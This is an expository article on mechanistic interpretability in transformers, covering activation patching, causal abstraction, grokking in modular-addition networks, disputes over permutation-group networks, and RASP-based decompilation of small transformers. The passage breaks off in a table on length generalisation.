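# Mechanistic interpretability and the search for discrete algorithms in large language models

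## What it would mean to find an algorithm inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, often billions of numbers, which training gradually adjusts until the predictions are good. Nobody writes down the procedure the model uses to add two numbers or pick the right pronoun. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover such procedures from the weights and from the numbers the network computes internally as it runs. The ideal result is a discrete algorithm, which is a finite set of named variables and definite steps, as in a short program.

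Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, since its vectors, matrices and activation functions account for everything it does. Researchers can also measure and change any of those numbers exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. They still lack a simpler description that a person can follow and that is true of the network.

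### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a table called the embedding gives each token a vector, or list of numbers, which is the token's first hidden state. Each layer in a stack then computes something from the hidden states and adds the result to them. At any depth, a token's hidden state is therefore the sum of its initial vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A hidden state has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

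Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work side by side and copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. For the token at position i, a head computes a weight A(i,j) for that token and for each earlier token j, and then adds to the hidden state at i the vector

W_O · Σ_j A(i,j) · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the hidden state of token j, and W_V and W_O are matrices fixed in training. The weights A determine which tokens the information comes from. The matrices determine which information it is and where in the hidden state it lands. A head typically works in a small space of 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can add to different directions of the hidden state without disturbing one another.

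The second part is the feed-forward or MLP block, which processes each token separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the hidden state has dimensions. Each neuron applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum of the hidden state's values. One such function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The result is a single number called the neuron's activation. The block multiplies the neuron's fixed output vector by this number and adds the result to the hidden state.

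After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the hidden state of the final token into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Elhage and colleagues' simplest case is a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. It can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Any more complex computation has to come from heads and neurons.

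Layers take their input from the hidden state through matrices and add their output to it, so rotating the whole space, and every matrix to match, would leave each prediction unchanged. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single number in the hidden state, such as the seventeenth, to mean anything by itself. If a model stores a variable in the hidden state, that variable may well lie along a direction that involves hundreds of the numbers at once.

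### Source code from a binary

The programme took shape in work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims, which they labelled speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which are directions in the space of neuron activations that match an understandable property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's head. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and that a person can read algorithms off those weights. The third, which they called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

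Their best evidence concerned neurons in the vision model InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle. The weights feeding such a neuron from simpler curve detectors were positive along the shape of the curve and small or negative elsewhere. The researchers then used this understanding to set all the weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. This is a demanding test, because weights based on a wrong explanation would be unlikely to reproduce the original behavior. Other neurons were harder to interpret. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which the researchers attributed to superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

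They had only what they called anecdotal evidence for universality, a couple of low-level features that recurred across several vision models. They thought the research could continue even if universality turned out to be false. But if every model worked differently inside, researchers would have to pick a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended this aim to language models by comparing it to reverse engineering software. A compiler turns source code, which programmers can read, into a binary, which runs but is nearly unreadable. Reverse engineers work back from the binary to source code, and Elhage and colleagues hoped to do the same with transformer weights. The comparison sets a high standard, because recovered source code has to account for the program's behavior on every input, not just the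 ones someone tried. They started small, with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLP blocks, because they had had much less success with neurons than with attention heads.

### Which parts matter

In current usage, a circuit is a subset of a model's components and the connections between them that is said to produce one behaviour. Researchers find it by interfering with the model and seeing what changes.

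The bluntest method is ablation, in which researchers replace a component's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and run the model again. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Either way, the result is hard to interpret. If ablating a component stops a model from completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the component may have carried the landmark's identity, the fact that the sentence is in English, or the fact that a place name should come next.

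Activation patching separates these. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component with its saved value. If the logit for "Paris" rises against the one for "Rome", the component carries information about the landmark, since the two prompts have everything else in common. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate the language of the prompt instead. (Usage varies: *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts patching as one kind of ablation.)

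Copying an activation from the altered prompt into the original one tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads can do a job alone, disabling only one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe real models with backup heads that become active only when a researcher disables the main head, and they cite an estimate that these backups restore about 70% of the lost effect.

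Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ablate everything outside it and ask how much of the behaviour is left. This is its faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compute it as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the gap between the logits of two competing answers and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. If the full model puts "Rome" 5 points above "Paris", the fully ablated model 1 point and the circuit 4 points, faithfulness is 3/4. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's gap. The value can also go above 1, when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, and for that reason Mueller and colleagues also score how far a method's circuits lie from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes. For arithmetic in Llama-3.1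 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, the best methods reached a distance of 0.00 to two decimals, against 0.75 for random circuits.

That figure is impressive, but it only concerns where the model does addition. A researcher can know exactly which heads and blocks the model needs and still not know how it adds.

### What "implements" means

Correct answers don't show which algorithm a model uses either, because different algorithms can compute the same function. One program might add three numbers as (x + y) + z and another as x + (y + z). Both always return the same sum, but the first has an intermediate variable for x + y, while the second has one for y + z.

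Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a definition that turns on this middle. A network implements an algorithm if there is a map from its internal states to the values of the algorithm's variables under which interventions match: changing a hidden state must change the output exactly as changing the corresponding variable would. If τ is the map, h a hidden state and v the variable it stands for, then for every input x and every replacement value h′ that the map covers,

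τ(network on x, with h set to h′) = algorithm on x, with v set to τ(h′)

The theory behind this is called causal abstraction. In practice, h′ comes from running the network on a second input, so the test is a form of activation patching.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains how to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm, using the example of a network that adds three numbers. Suppose someone proposes that when the network computes 2 + 3 + 4, a certain hidden state carries the sum of the first two numbers, 5. In a second run, on 1 + 6 + 5, the first two numbers sum to 7. The researcher copies the hidden state from the second run into the first. If the proposal is right, the network should now output 7 + 4 = 11, which differs from both original answers, 9 and 12.

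A wrong output can help show what the copied hidden state carries. An output of 9 would mean that the copy made no difference, so the later layers do not depend on that hidden state. An output of 12 would suggest that it carries the finished total, 8 (1 + 3 + 4) that it carries only the first number, and 13 (2 + 11) that it carries the sum of the second and third. One success is weak evidence, because the definition requires a match for every ordered pair of inputs, and three one-digit numbers give a thousand inputs and so a million pairs. The third number also needs its own location that passes the same test.

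A more familiar method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the partial sum from the hidden state. But a probe can read information that the network never uses, and Geiger and colleagues construct a network where this happens. The swap test is stricter because the copied value has to affect the output.

Even a full set of 11s doesn't show that the model added the first two numbers. A hidden state that held them side by side, without adding them, would also pass, since copying 1 and 6 together has the same effect as copying 7. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) found such a case in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, and found a location that passed every swap as a variable for "the first word entails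 the second" (as "dog" entails "mammal"). Closer inspection showed that it held the two words themselves. In a second network, trained to say whether two pairs of objects are alike in being matched or mismatched, the corresponding variable did not break down into representations of the individual objects, and they concluded that this network did compute the relation.

They also note that a perfect match is rare in practice. The usual measure, interchange intervention accuracy, is therefore the percentage of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If they match after 920 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 92%. For large models, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the realistic goal as approximate causal abstraction. An accuracy score means little without knowing what score to expect by chance. If half the swaps should leave the answer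 unchanged, swapping at a location that has no effect on the output already gives the right result for that half.

### A discrete variable in a continuous vector

A vector of real numbers can carry a variable with only two values because the map sends a whole region of the vector space to a single value. In Geiger, Harding and Icard's example, one neuron computes ReLU(a − b) and another computes ReLU(b − a) to compare inputs a and b. Both activations are zero if the inputs are equal, and one is positive if they differ. The map assigns "same" when the activations are equal and "different" when they are not, however large the positive one is. A digital chip similarly counts any voltage above some level as a 1. Patching can again test whether such a reading is correct, because swapping two states in the same region should leave the output unchanged.

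The regions need not line up with individual neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show this with a tiny network for logical AND, whose inputs are 0 or 1 and whose output counts as true when it is above zero. Its first layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees to give h₁ and h₂, and its output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, which is correct in every case. Suppose a researcher runs the network on (0, 1) but replaces h₁ with its value from (1, 1). If h₁ carried the first input, the network should behave as if it had seen (1, 1) and answer true, but the output is about −0.26, which is false. The first input is instead stored along a direction at an angle to the neurons. If the researcher rotates the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate there and rotates forward again, the output is about 0.08, which is true, and every such swap succeeds.

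In a real model, nobody knows the angle beforehand. Their method, distributed alignment search, finds it by gradient descent, adjusting a rotation until as many swaps as possible produce the correct output. The map has to stay simple because unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) discusses.

Mueller and colleagues applied the method to language models with between half a billion and eight billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, they looked for a variable holding the position of the right answer, and between 84% and 100% of swaps matched in the best layer. The method worked much less well for the schoolbook carry in two-digit addition. Replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47, which is zero, should turn 42 into 32. In the best layer, the match was 35% for Gemma-2 2B, which is no better than chance,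 and 65% for Llama-3.1 8B, the model whose arithmetic circuits had been so faithful. Either these models have no carry variable, or they represent it in a form that a rotation cannot find.

A somewhat more flexible map can seem to expose a carry variable that the model hardly needs. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) allowed a small linear transformation after the rotation and obtained a carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B that did far better on the swap test. When they ablated the two dimensions involved, accuracy on addition was 98.8%, against 99.1% for the intact model. They argue that the learned map ties together two unrelated directions in the hidden state, one that happens to separate sums with a carry from sums without and one that shifts the answer by ten. With the same method, they made the "carry" shift answers by amounts other than ten. In another model, they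 made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English does not have. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that backup components could hide some of the damage from an ablation, but the case against this carry variable is strong. Passing the swap test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, even when the map is linear.

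These definitions raise three questions about any proposed mechanism. Does the network approximate a discrete algorithm, or does it rely on heuristics, narrow rules that each help on only some inputs? Does the finding transfer to another prompt, another training run, or a larger model, as universality implies? And how does model size affect the search? Exact patching needs a separate run for every connection it tests, and Mueller and colleagues already found it too slow for their larger models, the biggest of which had eight billion parameters.

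## Modular addition: an algorithm recovered from a small network

One of the most complete explanations of a trained transformer is of a network that only does modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap round at some number p, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12, so that 10 + 3 gives 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113. The network reads three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and predicts the sum. It has four attention heads, 512 neurons, 128-dimensional hidden states and roughly 226,000 weights.

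There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. With so few inputs, a researcher can check an explanation against every one, which is impossible for a model that takes ordinary text.

### Adding by turning

The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, without using digits or carrying. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the procedure goes as follows.

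1. The embedding turns a into the pair cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), which is a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine the two pairs with the school identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. This gives the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/p.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). By the same identities, this is cos(2πk(a + b)/p) · cos(2πkc/p) + sin(2πk(a + b)/p) · sin(2πkc/p). The factors containing c are fixed numbers, so this step needs only a weighted sum.
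4. The network adds up these cosines over all the frequencies it uses, and the total is the logit for c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. If k and p share no factor greater than 1, that happens only when c is the right answer.

Take p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1. Step 1 gives (−0.90, 0.43) for a and (−0.22, −0.97) for b. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78, which is the point for 1 on the circle. Step 3 then gives these scores:

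| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The peak is at c = 1, which is correct, since 8 leaves 1 when divided by 7.

With p = 113, the points on the circle are much closer together. The right answer still scores 1, but the closest wrong answers score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985. Changing k doesn't help, because it only changes which wrong answers come second. The network could widen the gap by multiplying every score by a large number, but training penalised large weights. Using several frequencies widens the gap without such large weights, because different wrong answers come second at each frequency. Nanda and colleagues' network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five cosines count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

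### Evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. For p = 113 there are 56 possible frequencies. The embedding contained appreciable amounts of only six, and the later parts of the network hardly used one of those. The matrix that maps the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the other five frequencies. As step 2 requires, the neurons' activations along each direction followed the cosine or sine of the sum, which explained more than 90% of the variance. The formula in step 4 explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

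They then tested the explanation by removing parts of the network's computation and measuring the loss, which is lower when the network gives more probability to the right answers. The intact network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so what the explanation left out was slightly harmful. Blocking the ten directions between neurons and logits raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73).

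They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss went up by 3% and the accuracy didn't change. Replacing neurons with formulas is a stricter test than an ablation, as it was with Olah and colleagues' hand-set curve detectors.

### Grokking

The network learned its training examples quickly, but for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) it did badly on pairs that weren't among them. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%. This late generalisation is known as grokking, and Power and colleagues had reported it in small transformers in 2022.

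The network formed its algorithm gradually, before the sudden jump in accuracy on unseen pairs known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for traces of it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training data without them. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised and did not use the five frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, the wave-based circuit gradually took over, although accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only in the last phase, when the network lost its memorised answers.

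Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking all the weights, drives this change. The wave-based circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation, so it eventually replaces it. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty, and with enough training data they generalised without a delay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, credits this account of two competing circuits with correctly predicting "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it continues training on too little data.

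*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found some structure even in how a network memorises its training pairs. The network, which had no attention and used p = 23, first learned the pairs (a, b) whose mirror image (b, a) was also in the training set. Meanwhile, its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero, and it memorised those afterwards.

Grokking and the waves do not depend on the transformer architecture. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), some researchers suspected that the architecture caused grokking until others found it in plain feed-forward networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. Wave-like representations of numbers also appear in large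 language models.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks trained on the same task don't always learn the same algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many small transformers with p = 59. They call Nanda and colleagues' procedure the Clock and describe another, the Pizza, which also starts by placing the numbers on a circle.

The Clock has to multiply values that come from a by values that come from b. Attention can do this, because a head multiplies what it copies by a weight that itself depends on the input. The Pizza avoids the multiplication by taking the midpoint between the two points:

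midpoint = cos(πk(a − b)/p) · ( cos(πk(a + b)/p), sin(πk(a + b)/p) )

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line it is on. For this it needs absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can supply, and the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The score for c is then

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This is the Clock's score with an extra factor in front. With p = 7 and k = 1, the pairs 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all sum to 1 modulo 7. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, whereas the Pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. The Pizza's score is low when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet.

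Different sums should therefore be hard for the two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues measured how independent the right answer's score was of a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.85 for a standard transformer. For a transformer with attention fixed to a constant it was 0.17, as expected for the Pizza algorithm. When they kept only three of the circles in the embeddings, the standard transformer still got every sum right, and the constant-attention one got 91.4% right.

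How well a formula fits is a less reliable guide. After Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, but the Clock formula still explained 75%. Someone who had considered only the Clock might well have attributed the rest to noise. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar overlap for artificial data, where each algorithm's formulas explained 81% of the variance in the other's logits. Nanda and colleagues' 95% is well above both figures.

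Attention strength and network width largely determined which algorithm a network learned. Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of learned and constant attention, and found that the algorithm that networks learned changed fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as the share of learned attention increased. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues explain this by proposing that width strengthens the linear layers more than attention, which is plausible, though they didn't test it separately. Some networks near the boundary between the two algorithms may use both at once, on different circles.

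These results apply to only some of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Among the networks that solved the task, 34% of those with one layer had circular embeddings, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves, and they left most of these unexplained.

### A dispute over permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is roughly a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. Another is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five items, where combining means doing one reordering after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks handle all such groups in the same way. Their proposal uses a representation, ρ, which assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining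 the elements. In their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the Clock is a special case.

In a network trained on S5, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the neurons' activations that matched the product in the more important representation raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.

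Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to a typical neuron took only a few distinct values, and that permutations giving the same value belonged to the same coset, such as all those that send item 1 to place 5. In their example, each of the two permutations being combined contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to a neuron, and the contributions sum to zero if and only if the combined permutation sends 1 to 5. Any other sum rules out every permutation that sends 1 to 5, and enough eliminations of this kind leave the network with one permutation.

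They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the simple case of tracking whether a permutation is odd or even. They also proved that counting shared cosets produces scores that correlate with the traces, so much of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits both accounts. Finally, they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that a neuron responds to negative totals as well as positive ones. This lowered the loss, an improvement that only their account predicted.

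Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, re-examined the same kind of network and concluded that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. A neuron with both properties reads from a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For the most common of the larger representations of S5, these vectors are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

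Wu and colleagues tested explanations unusually strictly, by turning each one into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network faster than trying all 14,400 inputs. With their own explanation, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. With the coset explanation, they could guarantee nothing for any of the networks. They don't treat this as a refutation, because an inefficient translation of a correct explanation into a proof could also give a useless guarantee. A bigger problem for Stander and colleagues is that their interventions gave similar results on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true. Even with one hidden layer, a known task and every input available, three teams reached different explanations, and the best of them, Wu and colleagues', accounts for about half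 of the networks.

### One algorithm behind them all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the variety is superficial. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder limits the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets share only one number.

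A prime such as 113 can't be split up like this. McCracken and colleagues propose that a neuron with frequency k instead responds to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, which they call an approximate coset. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, so combining several frequencies leaves only one candidate. In feed-forward networks with one to four layers, the researchers could replace the neurons with fitted sine waves and keep perfect accuracy under a wide range of training settings. Deeper transformers also needed terms that depend directly on a + b. With p = 66, which isn't prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

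They also worked out how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m of them at random and weights them equally, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 113, a 90% probability and a margin of a tenth of the top score (δ = 0.1), six frequencies are enough, which is consistent with the five that Nanda and colleagues found. A modulus ten times larger needs only about two more, and in trained networks the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of p. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception that McCracken and colleagues can't explain. These networks learn every available frequency, but adding either a layer or a trainable embedding cuts the number to a handful.

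The unification is convincing within its scope, but it depends on leaving out what distinguished the algorithms. Its template requires a few random frequencies, and neurons that pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer. The Clock and the Pizza both satisfy it, yet different sums are hard for each. Researchers still distinguish between the two. *Grokking Can Be Steered* trained networks with several learning rules at p = 31, and all of them scored at least 0.976 on Zhong and colleagues' measure, well on the Clock's side.

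Chughtai and colleagues had similarly distinguished weak universality, where networks share a general method, from strong universality, where they share specific features and circuits. They found evidence for only the weak form. Networks that differed just in their random starting weights learned different representations, and different numbers of them. Later work by He and colleagues showed how this happens in modular addition. At the start of training, every neuron contains a little of each frequency. The frequency that starts strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest and crowds out the others. A researcher who has explained one network therefore knows what kind of thing to look for in the next, but has to find the frequencies again.

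### Waves that add up to a table

These networks take in whole numbers and output a whole number, but the computation in between uses continuous waves. Under the definition of causal abstraction, this can still be a discrete algorithm if the internal states sort cleanly into the values of a variable. The Clock's states do, because each value of the sum has its own point on every circle, and all pairs with that sum land on or near it. In the Pizza, pairs with the same sum share a line but lie at different distances from the centre, and different sums are hard to distinguish close to the centre. A single Pizza circle thus has a usable variable for the sum on most inputs, and the network relies on its other circles for the rest.

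He and colleagues worked out what happens when a network without attention uses every frequency. Each neuron's contribution contains the Pizza's extra factor, squared, along with other terms that cancel across neurons. For inputs x and y, candidate answer j and w = 2πk/p, multiplying out what remains gives

cos²(w(x − y)/2) · cos(w(x + y − j)) = ½ cos(w(x + y − j)) + ¼ cos(w(2x − j)) + ¼ cos(w(2y − j))

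Summing over all frequencies turns each cosine on the right into a function of j that has a spike at one value and is flat elsewhere. The tallest spike is at x + y, and two false ones, half as high, are at 2x and 2y. For 3 + 5 with p = 7, the logits are proportional to 2.5 for the right answer 1, 0.75 for 6 and for 3, and −1 for the other four. Used directly as logits, these values would give the right answer a probability of 68%. If training makes them all five times larger, that probability rises to 99.97%.

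In the limit, the waves add up to something like a lookup table with two small wrong entries in each row. The proof assumes neurons that square their input and a perfectly even spread of frequencies and phases. The network that He and colleagues trained used ReLU, but it still got every sum right when they replaced ReLU with squaring after training. A network with only five frequencies produces a much rougher table and depends more on the final step of picking the highest logit.

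Nanda and colleagues' network thus follows definite steps that fit in a few lines of code, as researchers hoped to find through reverse engineering, but its variables are cosines and sines, which take continuous values. The permutation networks have internal variables that are closer to discrete. Stander and colleagues tracked one neuron whose inputs were still spread out after 100,000 training steps. By step 130,000, the inputs had separate values for each coset, and the variation within cosets was less than a hundred-thousandth of the total.

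## Extracting whole programs from small transformers

Researchers worked out the algorithms for modular addition and permutations by hand, and what they found depended partly on what they thought to look for. A method that automatically turned a trained network into a program would reduce this dependence. It would need a suitable programming language, because ordinary languages such as Python have open-ended loops, which a transformer lacks.

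### A language that fits the architecture

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small language called RASP for this purpose. Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each token of the input. A program starts with two of them, the tokens and their positions (indices), and makes new ones with three kinds of operation:

- An elementwise operation computes something at each position separately, as an MLP block does.
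- Select compares two sequences and marks, for each position, the positions that meet some condition. It plays the role of a head's attention weights.
- Aggregate averages a sequence's values over the marked positions, much as a head combines what it copies.

This program computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x   = (tokens == "x")
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
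result = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the result is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Since a transformer has a fixed number of layers, RASP has no loops that run longer on some inputs than on others. A programmer can therefore work out from a RASP program how many layers and heads are enough for the task. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer with the two layers needed for one of their counting programs, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. But they had trained it to copy the program's attention patterns as well as to give the right answers, so the result doesn't show that a transformer would learn the program from the answers alone. Weiss and colleagues didn't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, or in any other programming language.

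*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler first represents the program as a graph and computes every value each variable could take. It then translates each elementwise operation into an MLP block and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, and arranges these in layers so every step comes after the steps it depends on. Finally, it gives each variable its own directions in the hidden state and fills in the weight matrices. The program for counting x's becomes a network with a 14-dimensional hidden state, with twelve dimensions for the input, one for is_x and one for the result.

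Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability methods because the right answer is known in advance. But they are unusually easy to interpret, since no two variables share a direction. Lindner and colleagues made them more realistic by compressing the hidden state into fewer dimensions with a learned projection. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in superposition.

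*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, an early method for turning a network into a program. It worked on recurrent networks, an older architecture that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries its memory forward in a hidden state. MIPS converted the hidden states into whole numbers, which gave a finite state machine (a list of states with rules for moving between them). It then searched for formulas that described the rules and wrote them out in Python. MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not. GPT-4, which had human-written code to learn from, solved 30. The method is poorly suited to transformers, which have no single running state because each token can draw on the hidden states of all the tokens before it.

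### Decompiling trained transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small transformers that they had trained in the ordinary way. They first rewrote each entire network as a program in their own dialect of RASP, which uses the same weighted averages as real attention.

The rewriting relies on a hidden state being a sum. At the start, it is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. A head in the first layer copies both, which produces two new variables, an average of earlier tokens and an average of earlier positions. The head's attention weights depend on four comparisons (token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position), and each comparison gets its own line of the program. A network with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13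 lines.

Later heads copy everything earlier heads produced, so the program grows exponentially with depth. One network with four layers and four heads per layer became a program of 16,201,616 lines. The number of dimensions in the hidden state does not affect the program's length, because most variables list a value for each word in the vocabulary or each position, rather than for each dimension. Listing values this way also makes the variables easier to interpret.

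The translation is exact as long as layer normalisation can be replaced with division by a constant. This step rescales each hidden state before a layer uses it, normally dividing by a number that depends on the hidden state itself.

Huang and colleagues then look for a small part of the program that can reproduce the network's behaviour. They put an adjustable gate on every connection and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the output close to the original. Where a gate closes, a learned constant replaces the signal. They begin with whole heads and MLP blocks and split only those that remain into finer pieces, to avoid writing out millions of lines. Where they can, they replace the remaining matrices with simple named operations, such as "is the same token" or "is one position earlier". They count a decompilation as successful if the program and the network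 make the same predictions, at every position that counts, on at least 90% of inputs.

The program extracted from the network that finds the most frequent character in a string shrank from 16 million lines to three. The first line averages all the tokens to get each character's share of the string, the second turns the shares into logits, and the third makes the prediction. A single-layer network gave an equivalent program.

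Copying a list of distinct numbers takes two look-ups. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just repeated 14. The first look-up has already recorded, at each position, the token that came before it. The second finds the position whose preceding token was 14, and the program outputs the token there, 23. Researchers had previously found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models.

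The program for nested brackets, with a maximum depth of four, also works with averages. It computes the shares of the tokens so far that are opening brackets, closing brackets and the start token. It then allows another opening bracket only if the opening share exceeds the closing share by less than four times the start token's share. Each string has exactly one start token, so this is the same as checking that fewer than four brackets are open, however long the string is.

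These programs are not always fully readable. Named operations replaced only 34% of the select steps and 19% of the MLP steps, and a person has to interpret the rest from tables of numbers. In the sorting program, for example, one such table makes each number select the smallest number above it.

### Programs and longer inputs

Huang and colleagues wanted to test a conjecture from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023). If a short RASP program solves a task, the conjecture goes, then a transformer trained on short inputs will also cope with longer ones. They trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. For each task they kept the network that did best on long inputs:

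| | Handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
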